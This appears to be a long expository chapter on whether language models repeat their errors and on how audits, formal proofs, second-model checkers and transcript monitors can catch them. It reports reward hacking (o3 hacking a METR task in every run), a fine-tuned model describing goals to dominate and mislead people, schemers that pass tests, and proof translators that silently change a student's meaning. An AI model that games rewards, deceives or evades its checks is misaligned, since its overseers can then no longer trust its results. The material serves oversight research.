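KataGo's loop error persisted as the program grew stronger, but one error in one Go program is weak evidence about language models. Three studies have measured whether a language model's mistakes repeat when it answers the same question again, and their main results conflict. Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of larger models are sometimes more scattered. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that scattered errors shrink as models grow, while repeated ones don't. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the Hägele team's data and found less scatter in larger models. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study counted.

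### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times. They changed the random seed each time and, in the multiple-choice tests, also changed the example questions in the prompt. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. For each question,

error = bias² + variance

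The researchers calculate error-incoherence over all the questions together:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, none of its error comes from a stable tendency.

One version of the measure uses squared differences. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because it is off by 1 on each option. The average error is 0.4. The model's average answer puts 80% on the right option and 20% on the wrong one, so bias² is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The remaining 0.32 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8.

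If the model picks the right option only 20% of the time, the average error is 1.6, bias² is 1.28 and the variance is again 0.32, so error-incoherence falls to 0.2. The answers are as scattered as before, and the measure has dropped only because the model is wrong more often. With two options, this version of error-incoherence always equals the model's accuracy on the question.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

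The study, from summer 2025, mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), MMLU exam questions, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They were also tested on fixing real software problems (SWE-bench).

The firmest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. When the researchers sorted questions by a model's average reasoning length, this held for every model and type of task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same.

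This second comparison rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. A model might reason longer on the attempts where it is undecided. Some questions may also have plausible long arguments for several options but a plausible short argument for only one. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't automatically scatter the answers.

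The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of questions, and both bias and variance fell. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions, so error-incoherence fell with size, but bias fell faster on the hardest group, so error-incoherence rose there, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

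Two other comparisons showed a clearer rise. In one, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a single goal. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey collected opinions, so it has no right answers against which to measure errors.

In the other comparison, the researchers trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. However, these models ran without randomness, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance came from differences between starting points, so the experiment does not test whether errors repeat when a tester asks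 the same question again.

### What averaging leaves behind

Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. For example, if bias² is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to about 0.009 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.11. Almost all the remaining error would be bias, so error-incoherence would fall to about 9%.

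Averaging works when a model can answer the same question many times. It is much less practical when a model acts in the world, because some actions, such as deleting files, can't be undone and tried again.

A flaw in the training objective is a kind of bias, so averaging won't remove it. Hägele and colleagues worry that it would come to dominate a model's error. In a simplified example, scatter contributes 0.20 to the error, the model's own stable mistakes contribute 0.10, and a flaw in its objective contributes 0.01. If each new generation halves the first two and leaves the third unchanged, then after six generations the total error has fallen by 95%, and the flaw's share of it has grown from 3% to 68%.

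The researchers saw no meaningful flaw of this kind in their tasks, but the software problems show how they could have missed one. Their target on SWE-bench was a program that passes all the unit tests, so a program that passed by exploiting a weakness in the tests would have counted as having no error. A study of this kind can measure how ordinary failures vary, but it needs a separate source of correct answers to measure reward hacking.

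In a revised blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable systems seldom pursue stable goals that nobody trained them to have, reward hacking and badly chosen objectives deserve relatively more attention. Their headline tends to obscure this conclusion. They set aside flawed rewards as the exception, so their work doesn't contradict the claim that such rewards produce repeatable errors.

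### The same mistake fifteen times

Tan and colleagues counted errors directly instead of dividing them into bias and variance. They took a model's single most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). If the first answer was wrong and all 15 had the same meaning as the first, they called it a self-consistent error, which is a strict form of repeatable error. If any of the 15 differed in meaning, they called the error inconsistent.

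They applied this to nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). As models grew, inconsistent errors fell markedly while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so a growing share of the remaining errors were self-consistent.

The definition makes the count sensitive to small changes in confidence. A wrong answer that a model gives 80% of the time has only a 4% chance of appearing in all 15 samples. At 95% the chance is 46%, and at 99% it is 86%. If a larger model becomes surer of a mistake that a smaller one already made most of the time, the mistake can move from the inconsistent category to the self-consistent one. The number of self-consistent errors could therefore stay level because the larger model corrects some old mistakes and repeats others more consistently. Tan and colleagues don't separate these two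 effects, but the distinction doesn't matter to somebody relying on repeated sampling, which misses any error that appears in every sample.

Repeated sampling is also the basis of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' detector for errors that vary, which computes

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, H is 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, H is 0, which the detector treats as a sign that the answer is right.

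Tan and colleagues tested this and three other detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
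|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| How probable the model found its own wording | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy failed almost directly because of how the researchers chose the errors. They selected wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of those answers had to be about zero. Some right answers vary a little from sample to sample, so the method rates them as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors, which explains the scores below 0.5.

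The other rows carry more information, because those detectors don't compare samples. The model's own judgement of its answer was noticeably worse on repeated errors, and so was the classifier, though it stayed well above chance. Repeated errors apparently look more like knowledge from the inside as well. (Tan and colleagues' own remedy adds evidence from a second model.)

The study doesn't establish what causes these errors. The researchers suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and leave the question to later experiments. The results give no particular reason to blame a flawed reward.

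### Eight right answers and one wrong

Graham and colleagues objected to how Hägele's team measured incoherence. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's published code.

| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, three with one wrong answer and two with the other | 0.997 |
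| Three right, three with each of the wrong answers | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. A model that leans slightly towards the right answer scores a little higher than one that picks at random.

This happens because the main version of the measure averages with a geometric mean, which puts nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If g is the share of attempts that give the right answer and m is the share that give the most common answer, then bias is roughly proportional to m − g, variance to 1 − m and error to 1 − g. In the first row, the most common answer is the right one, so m and g are both 8/9. Bias disappears and the single mistake counts entirely as variance. In the second row, m is 8/9 and g is 1/9, so variance divided by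 error is (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125.

Changing the average hardly helps, although Graham and colleagues treat the geometric mean as the central problem. The version with squared differences gives 0.89 and 0.11 for the same two rows. The pattern arises because the measure is a share of the error. That choice can be defended, because a model that is right eight times out of nine has no stable tendency to get the question wrong, and a majority vote would remove its one mistake. It makes sense to call that error incoherent, but readers could easily take the word to describe the model, which would be misleading.

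The same arithmetic can produce a rising trend when every kind of error is falling. In an invented example, two models attempt the same questions ten times each. The smaller model gets 20 questions wrong every time and each of another 20 wrong twice. The larger model gets 5 questions wrong every time and each of that second 20 wrong once. Both models always answer the rest correctly.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
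|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts on questions it always gets wrong | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong attempts on questions it usually gets right | 40 | 20 |
| Error-incoherence | 17% | 29% |

The larger model changes its answers half as often, but its error-incoherence is higher because its repeated mistakes fell by an even larger proportion. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the main reported trend with model size.

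They then measured the original answers in four other ways: the entropy of a model's answers, how often two attempts at a question disagree, how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer, and how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

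This is good evidence that larger models' answers vary less on a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't mean that their mistakes repeat more. The first three measures ignore which answer is right, so a model improves on all of them if its answers to a question used to vary and it now gives the right one every time.

### The forum debate

Readers had raised the same difficulty months earlier. An online post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it is extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition. The post's author asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals against people's interests. The author also points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. (The model that learned from majority votes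 to answer 0 to every problem is a real example.)

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepted the description of the broken model but thought the imagined one would be in a much better position. He thought any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. He explicitly excluded models whose training had rewarded the wrong thing, and referred to reward hacking. Neither side takes a high error-incoherence score as evidence against reward hacking, so they are closer on this point than their tone suggests.

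They disagreed more sharply about model size. The critic noted that for Gemma 3 on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and regarded the rises for Qwen3 as noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that error-incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings and that only one was mixed. But those two settings are the survey and the very small models imitating a program. The mixed one is the only setting that tested actual language models on questions. The critic has the better case here, though the data do fit Sohl-Dickstein's more careful statement that greater intelligence doesn't *consistently* reduce error-incoherence.

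Another objection concerns what bias means. The small models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, and the critic argued that their failures don't show how a capable system with a different aim would behave. The critic also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well during tests and pursue their own goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the definition of bias well, since it would reliably bring about an outcome its designers didn't want.

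That answer works for the definition but not for the measurement. A schemer that gives the right answer whenever somebody tests it has no bias on the test. Its errors would appear only in situations the tester had not sampled, so the tester could not compute their bias or variance. The same is true of a reward hack that passes every test in use.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that developers work to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. He expects measured trends in that division to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in total error have held up well as models grew, which lends his view some support. But the split between bias and variance is harder to extrapolate, because the direction of its trend already depends on how hard the questions are.

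After this exchange, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the original blog post, which the team had written hastily. They revised it to refer throughout to incoherence of *errors* and to describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. In the discussion under the critical post, a team member proposed the more exact term "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished it from whether errors within a single piece of work agree with one another. For example, a model could misread a contract's first clause at random and then interpret every later clause to match. Its errors would be consistent within each attempt but differ between attempts.

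### Contradictions on 175 plain questions

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test. They argued that even a perfectly coherent model may give different answers to a question that has several readings, or to one where it has no preference. They therefore wrote 175 short questions intended to make both cases unlikely. One is whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the wallet back. In another, a user who has had four beers wants to hear that it's fine to drive home.

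Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together, and the researchers computed the entropy of the groups, H, and converted it into an effective number of positions, e^H. Twenty answers in one group give 1, an even split between two groups gives 2, and one dissenting answer among 20 gives 1.22. A second, smaller judge agreed 92% of the time on whether a set of answers contained more than one position.

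The 16 ordinary models, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. The share of questions on which a model took the same position in all 20 answers ranged from 71% to 94%.

Graham and colleagues compared them with versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. One version, the reward-hacks model, was trained on examples in which the answer exploits a stated metric instead of doing the task. This model and one trained to write insecure code contradicted themselves most, and the insecure-code model averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When asked whether it had goals that its developers didn't intend, the reward-hacks model sometimes answered that it aimed to dominate and mislead people. Other times it answered that it had no hidden goals, then described a secret protocol that put engagement ahead of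 accuracy.

A smaller test used 20 factual questions, each asked in a neutral wording and with two irrelevant changes of framing, such as a promised tip or a threat. Every ordinary model took the same position in all 60 answers to at least 17 of the questions. The reward-hacks model did not do so for any question. Most of its variation appeared even when the framing stayed the same, so the framing changes were not the main cause.

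This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that reward hacking makes errors repeatable. The model learned by imitating a fixed set of hacks, and no reward selected among its own attempts, so its training left out the process by which a systematic verifier error makes a particular answer more common. The questions also concerned the model's goals, values and advice. The researchers didn't measure whether it hacked in the same way each time, and a model could exploit every metric it sees while describing itself differently in each conversation.

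The extra training also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 94% to 74%, so some of the contradictions may reflect a general loss of ability. When the researchers added reasoning to the training examples, the score recovered to 85% and the contradictions became less frequent, but they were still much more common than in ordinary models. For two other models that had learned to slant answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought contradictions back to the normal level. The researchers didn't report results of this remedy for the reward-hacks model.

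The low figures for ordinary models also need careful interpretation. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they acknowledge that the questions they consider clear-cut overlap with those developers train models to answer firmly. Companies have good reason to make a chatbot reject drunk driving every time, so its consistency on that question is weak evidence about how it behaves on an unfamiliar problem at the edge of its ability.

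### Short questions and long tasks

In all three studies, scatter shrank in absolute terms as language models grew, at least on fixed questions with known answers. Variance fell in the study by Hägele's team, inconsistent errors fell in Tan's, and all four of Graham's alternative measures fell. The results differ for repeated errors. Bias also fell with size on MMLU, but the number of self-consistent errors in Tan's study stayed level.

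The answer depends partly on how consistency is defined. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 attempts, the bias-variance split assigns about 93% of the error to bias, but Tan and colleagues would class the error as inconsistent. Bias can therefore fall as a larger model corrects many of the mistakes a smaller one makes on most attempts, while the number of mistakes repeated on every attempt stays the same.

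The kind of question probably matters too. A trivia question mostly tests whether a model has learned a fact. If it has learned the wrong fact, it will retrieve that fact again on further attempts, and reasoning won't supply the right one. On an MMLU question, reasoning may lead a model to the right answer even when its first idea is wrong. The two studies' results are most similar on the easiest MMLU questions, where models reasoned least. There, error-incoherence fell with model size, so a growing share of the remaining error was stable, as in Tan's results.

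Longer tasks, however, tend to make errors less consistent. An agent that edits a large program makes many decisions, and an unlucky one early on can make two attempts diverge. This fits the higher error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found for longer sequences of actions. Since people give stronger models longer tasks, improvement could make errors on any given task more repeatable without making the errors users encounter more repeatable overall. Sohl-Dickstein's forecast of scattered failures depends on longer tasks reducing consistency more than greater ability increases it, and none of the studies followed models as both their ability and the length of their tasks grew.

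A loophole can also make a model fail long tasks in a consistent way. METR's research-engineering tasks take far longer than a trivia question, yet o3 hacked one of them in every run. There were many ways to fail that task honestly but one easy way to get a high score. Variation among honest failures therefore doesn't predict how consistent reward hacks will be.

### Repeated errors and broken rules

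Even if we knew whether models repeat the same errors more often as they improve, we wouldn't know how much consistency checks miss. All three studies compared answers to the same question, sometimes framed differently. None tested whether repeated wrong answers break rules that connect different questions, such as the negation rule.

A model can give steady answers when a question is repeated and still contradict itself across related questions, as GPT-OSS-120B did in its forecasts. For a model like that, less scatter makes it more useful to check answers against rules that link the questions, because the contradictions are stable enough to reproduce. But if the repeated errors come from a coherent false belief, neither repeating questions nor checking those rules will catch them.

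An experiment could separate these cases by extending the work of Tan and colleagues. A tester would collect the errors that each model repeats in every sample, ask related questions about each one, and count how many of the errors violate a rule. Doing this for small and large models would show whether rule-consistent errors are becoming more common or only making up a larger share of the remaining errors. To find out whether rewards are responsible, the tester would also have to train copies of the same original model, some with a sound verifier and others with a flawed one, and compare them.

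## Checking against known answers, outcomes and other models

If a model repeats a wrong answer that satisfies every consistency rule, a tester can expose the error only with information from outside the model's answers. The tester can use cases with known answers, events that settle a question, computer-checked proofs or other models, but none of these works for every question.

### How many known answers an audit needs

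In an audit, somebody picks some of the model's answers at random and finds out, independently of the model, whether they are right. If the model is wrong in a share r of cases, the chance that n random cases include none of its errors is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model is wrong 1% of the time, an audit of 100 cases has about a 63% chance of catching at least one error, and an audit of 300 has about a 95% chance. If the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 cases. As with the multiplication programs, the total number of answers hardly affects how many need to be checked.

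A model can answer all 300 questions in an audit correctly and still give many wrong answers in use. A model with a 1% error rate would pass such an audit one time in twenty, and if it gave a million answers a day, about 10,000 of them would be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) shows how easily a smaller audit can miss errors of this size. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests on each one. The worst program failed 9,656 of them, nearly 1%. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

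The calculation also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be picked. Suppose a medical model answers a million questions and gets 1% wrong, but all 10,000 errors concern rare diseases that no doctor can yet diagnose with certainty. An auditor who samples from confirmed diagnoses could check 300 cases or 300,000 and find no errors. This is likely to be normal with a superhuman system, because the questions people can already answer tend to be the easier ones, while the system is most useful on the others.

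Even when every case has a known answer, a random sample contains mostly common cases and can miss errors in rare ones. KataGo's loop error, for example, seldom came up until an opponent set out to cause it. An auditor can sample a particular kind of case separately, but only if they already suspect it causes errors.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues, who showed that you can't tell from a training record which accepted answers are wrong, also designed a way to use audits during training. Their method adds a correction against accepted answers that an audit has found to be wrong, after removing any part of the correction that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate is rising. If the verifier accepts every right answer, its acceptance rate is the share of right answers plus the share of hacks, the wrong answers it accepts. The correction doesn't change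 how fast this total grows, so any share it takes from hacks goes to right answers.

In a simplified experiment, the push without that removal initially made both right answers and hacks less common, because they depended on the same parameters.

Moya and colleagues tried the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training and applied the correction, 97.2% of the model's answers to new problems were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

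A quarter was probably enough because there was essentially one hack, and it appeared in the audited answers as often as in the rest. The mathematical guarantee has stricter conditions. The verifier must never reject a right answer and must stay the same throughout training, the audits must cover every hack the model produces, and the correction must remain effective as the model changes. Under these conditions, the upper limit on the share of hacks among accepted answers moves exponentially towards

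D / (4λκ)

where D is the most that training pushes towards hacks, λ is the weight of the correction, and κ measures how effectively the correction acts on hacks. A strong correction can therefore make the limit small, but not zero if training keeps pushing the other way.

Partial auditing can still work if the adjustment that suppresses the audited hacks also suppresses the others. If auditors check a random quarter of the answers, each hack they find counts four times, because it also represents hacks in the answers nobody checked. If they check one in a thousand, each counts a thousand times, and a few chance findings can push the correction in the wrong direction. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that nobody could ever audit, so the medical model's errors on undiagnosable diseases would remain.

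### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers can be checked against outcomes without an expert. A game of Go usually ends within hours, and nobody can dispute who won. But the result doesn't identify which of a couple of hundred moves was the mistake, and it tests only the positions that arose against that opponent, which may be why self-play didn't correct KataGo's loop error.

Forecasts take longer to check, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. The invented forecaster with coherent but wrong beliefs gave a ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting, when the true figure was 80%. If the ceasefire lasts, the forecast could still be right, since events with a 40% chance often happen. Suppose the forecaster gives 40% for ten unrelated ceasefires, and eight of them last. If 40% were right, eight or more would last only about 1.2% of the time, so this result is good evidence of a mistake.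 The ceasefires have to be unrelated because ten forecasts that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one.

Testers can't score a forecast about 2035 until 2035, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model that made it. Testers can use questions that resolve within weeks, but a model may forecast those well and still be wrong about slow changes. They can also ask about the past, but the model's training data may already include what happened.

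### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical claims can be tested faster because there is no event to wait for. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models must first write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A trusted core program then checks every step, so nobody has to find the argument convincing. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its author intended.

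*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. The correct formal statement is that if the set contains at least one point, then it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y in the set. If the translator forgets the condition that the set contains a point, the statement is false for the empty set, so no valid proof exists. Reversing the order of x and y is a worse error. The statement becomes that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high, which is always true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, although it has nothing to do with maxima. A model rewarded for proving its own translations would therefore receive full reward for this mistranslation.

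A translation can also repair the mistake that the check was supposed to find. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction: the original step is invalid, but its formal version is true. (The opposite, turning a valid step into a false statement, is error induction.)

*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often a system that checks students' proofs one step at a time translated those steps unfaithfully into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not compile the faithful translation, so the system kept revising it until it compiled, which removed the slip. The system did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong.

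*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes the same problem with a whole proof. A user gave ChatGPT-6 an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used a different argument. The successful check showed that the theorem was true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as confirmation of the original proof.

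### A second model reads the answer

Most questions outside mathematics have no formal version, and many have no outcome that arrives in time to check the answer. A second model can be used to check answers to any of them. Tan and colleagues noticed that language models often differ in the errors they repeat. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time.

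They used this to build a detector. The second model reads the question and the first model's response, and a classifier trained on its internal state estimates whether the response is wrong. Another classifier does the same with the first model's internal state, and the detector combines the two estimates:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's estimate + λ × second model's estimate

Tan and colleagues chose the weight λ that worked best on separate validation data. Across four models and two sets of questions, adding the second model raised the average score on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gain was larger, from 0.75 to 0.83, when they trained the classifiers on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse.

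They also compared several second models for checking Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Its own internal state gave a score of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small Llama model did worse alone than the model it was checking, but the combination beat both, so the small model must have added information the original lacked. With the two large models, nearly all the gain came from the checker being stronger than the original model. For Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the original model no weight. This is less encouraging for superhuman systems, because the strongest model has no stronger model to check it. The classifiers also need examples that somebody has marked right or wrong, so the method still depends on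 known answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Other evidence suggests that models make the same mistakes more often than the 9.6% figure implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

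Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Choosing a checker from a different company may therefore give a tester much less independence than expected.

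The 60% and the 9.6% can both be right, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if the second model is wrong on 16 of 100 questions that the first always gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those 16, the overlap is 9.6% of the 100. Tan and colleagues' test was also stricter, because Llama had to repeat the error in every sample. Their questions didn't list possible answers, so two models were less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

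Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models' mistakes overlap more. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of a strong model's apparent errors.

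Similarity between models also biases how they grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%.

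### How correlation erodes a second opinion

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows what this costs. Suppose two models judge false claims, and they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Take a model that accepts 5% of false claims and a checker that accepts 10%.

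| Correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the model's errors that the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. At a correlation of 0.3, it misses about half of the model's errors, five times as many as an independent checker would.

Choosing a checker from another family of models did not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared classifiers that read the internal states of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. However, both classifiers in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, only slightly less than the 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type, pairs from different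 families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

Adding more models has limits too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

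9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

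Models can also all fail on the same question more often than the average correlation between pairs suggests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlation between pairs predicted. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer to those problems, though if their wrong answers differed, the disagreement would have warned a tester. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when the answer options were removed, every model failed on 10 of 79.

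### Twenty-seven programs and their successors

Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether separate teams make different mistakes. Engineers were already running two or more versions of a program in aircraft and railway signalling because they expected that the versions would rarely fail together. Some also proposed testing software by treating an output as right whenever two versions agreed, the same way a tester uses a second AI model.

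Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The students came from two universities and had instructions not to discuss the work, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Some parts of the problem led students to make the same mistake. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these. Because of this mistake, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of them among the 231.

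*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

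Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a majority vote among three failed 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a vote among three would have failed fewer than one test in a million on average, so the independence prediction was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Shared errors that a contradiction can reveal

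A consistency check may still expose a falsehood that two models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with its true opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and asked each model about the two separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

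Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check proves that they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, but the actual figure is 10%.

In the models' ordinary answers, this check caught between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the set of questions. But the models tended to say yes to almost anything, and so to accept both claims. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for that tendency, the check caught 30% to 78%. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models was wrong in a way that fitted the rule. These were open models that answered without reasoning first, so the percentages may differ for current systems. Gorbett and colleagues expect the check to catch the least in models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because nearly all the errors those models share would fit the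 rule.

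## Reading the reasoning and the internal state

Even when an answer passes every consistency check and convinces a second model, how the first model produced it may reveal a problem. In Wahi's contract reviews, for example, one agent's reasoning showed that it was copying the answer key. An evaluator can look for such evidence in the transcript, which records a model's reasoning and actions, or in the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

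### Monitors that read transcripts

A transcript monitor is usually another language model that reads the task and the monitored model's reasoning, actions and answer, then estimates how likely the work is to be a reward hack. This differs from estimating whether the answer is wrong, since a model can copy a correct answer or make an honest mistake.

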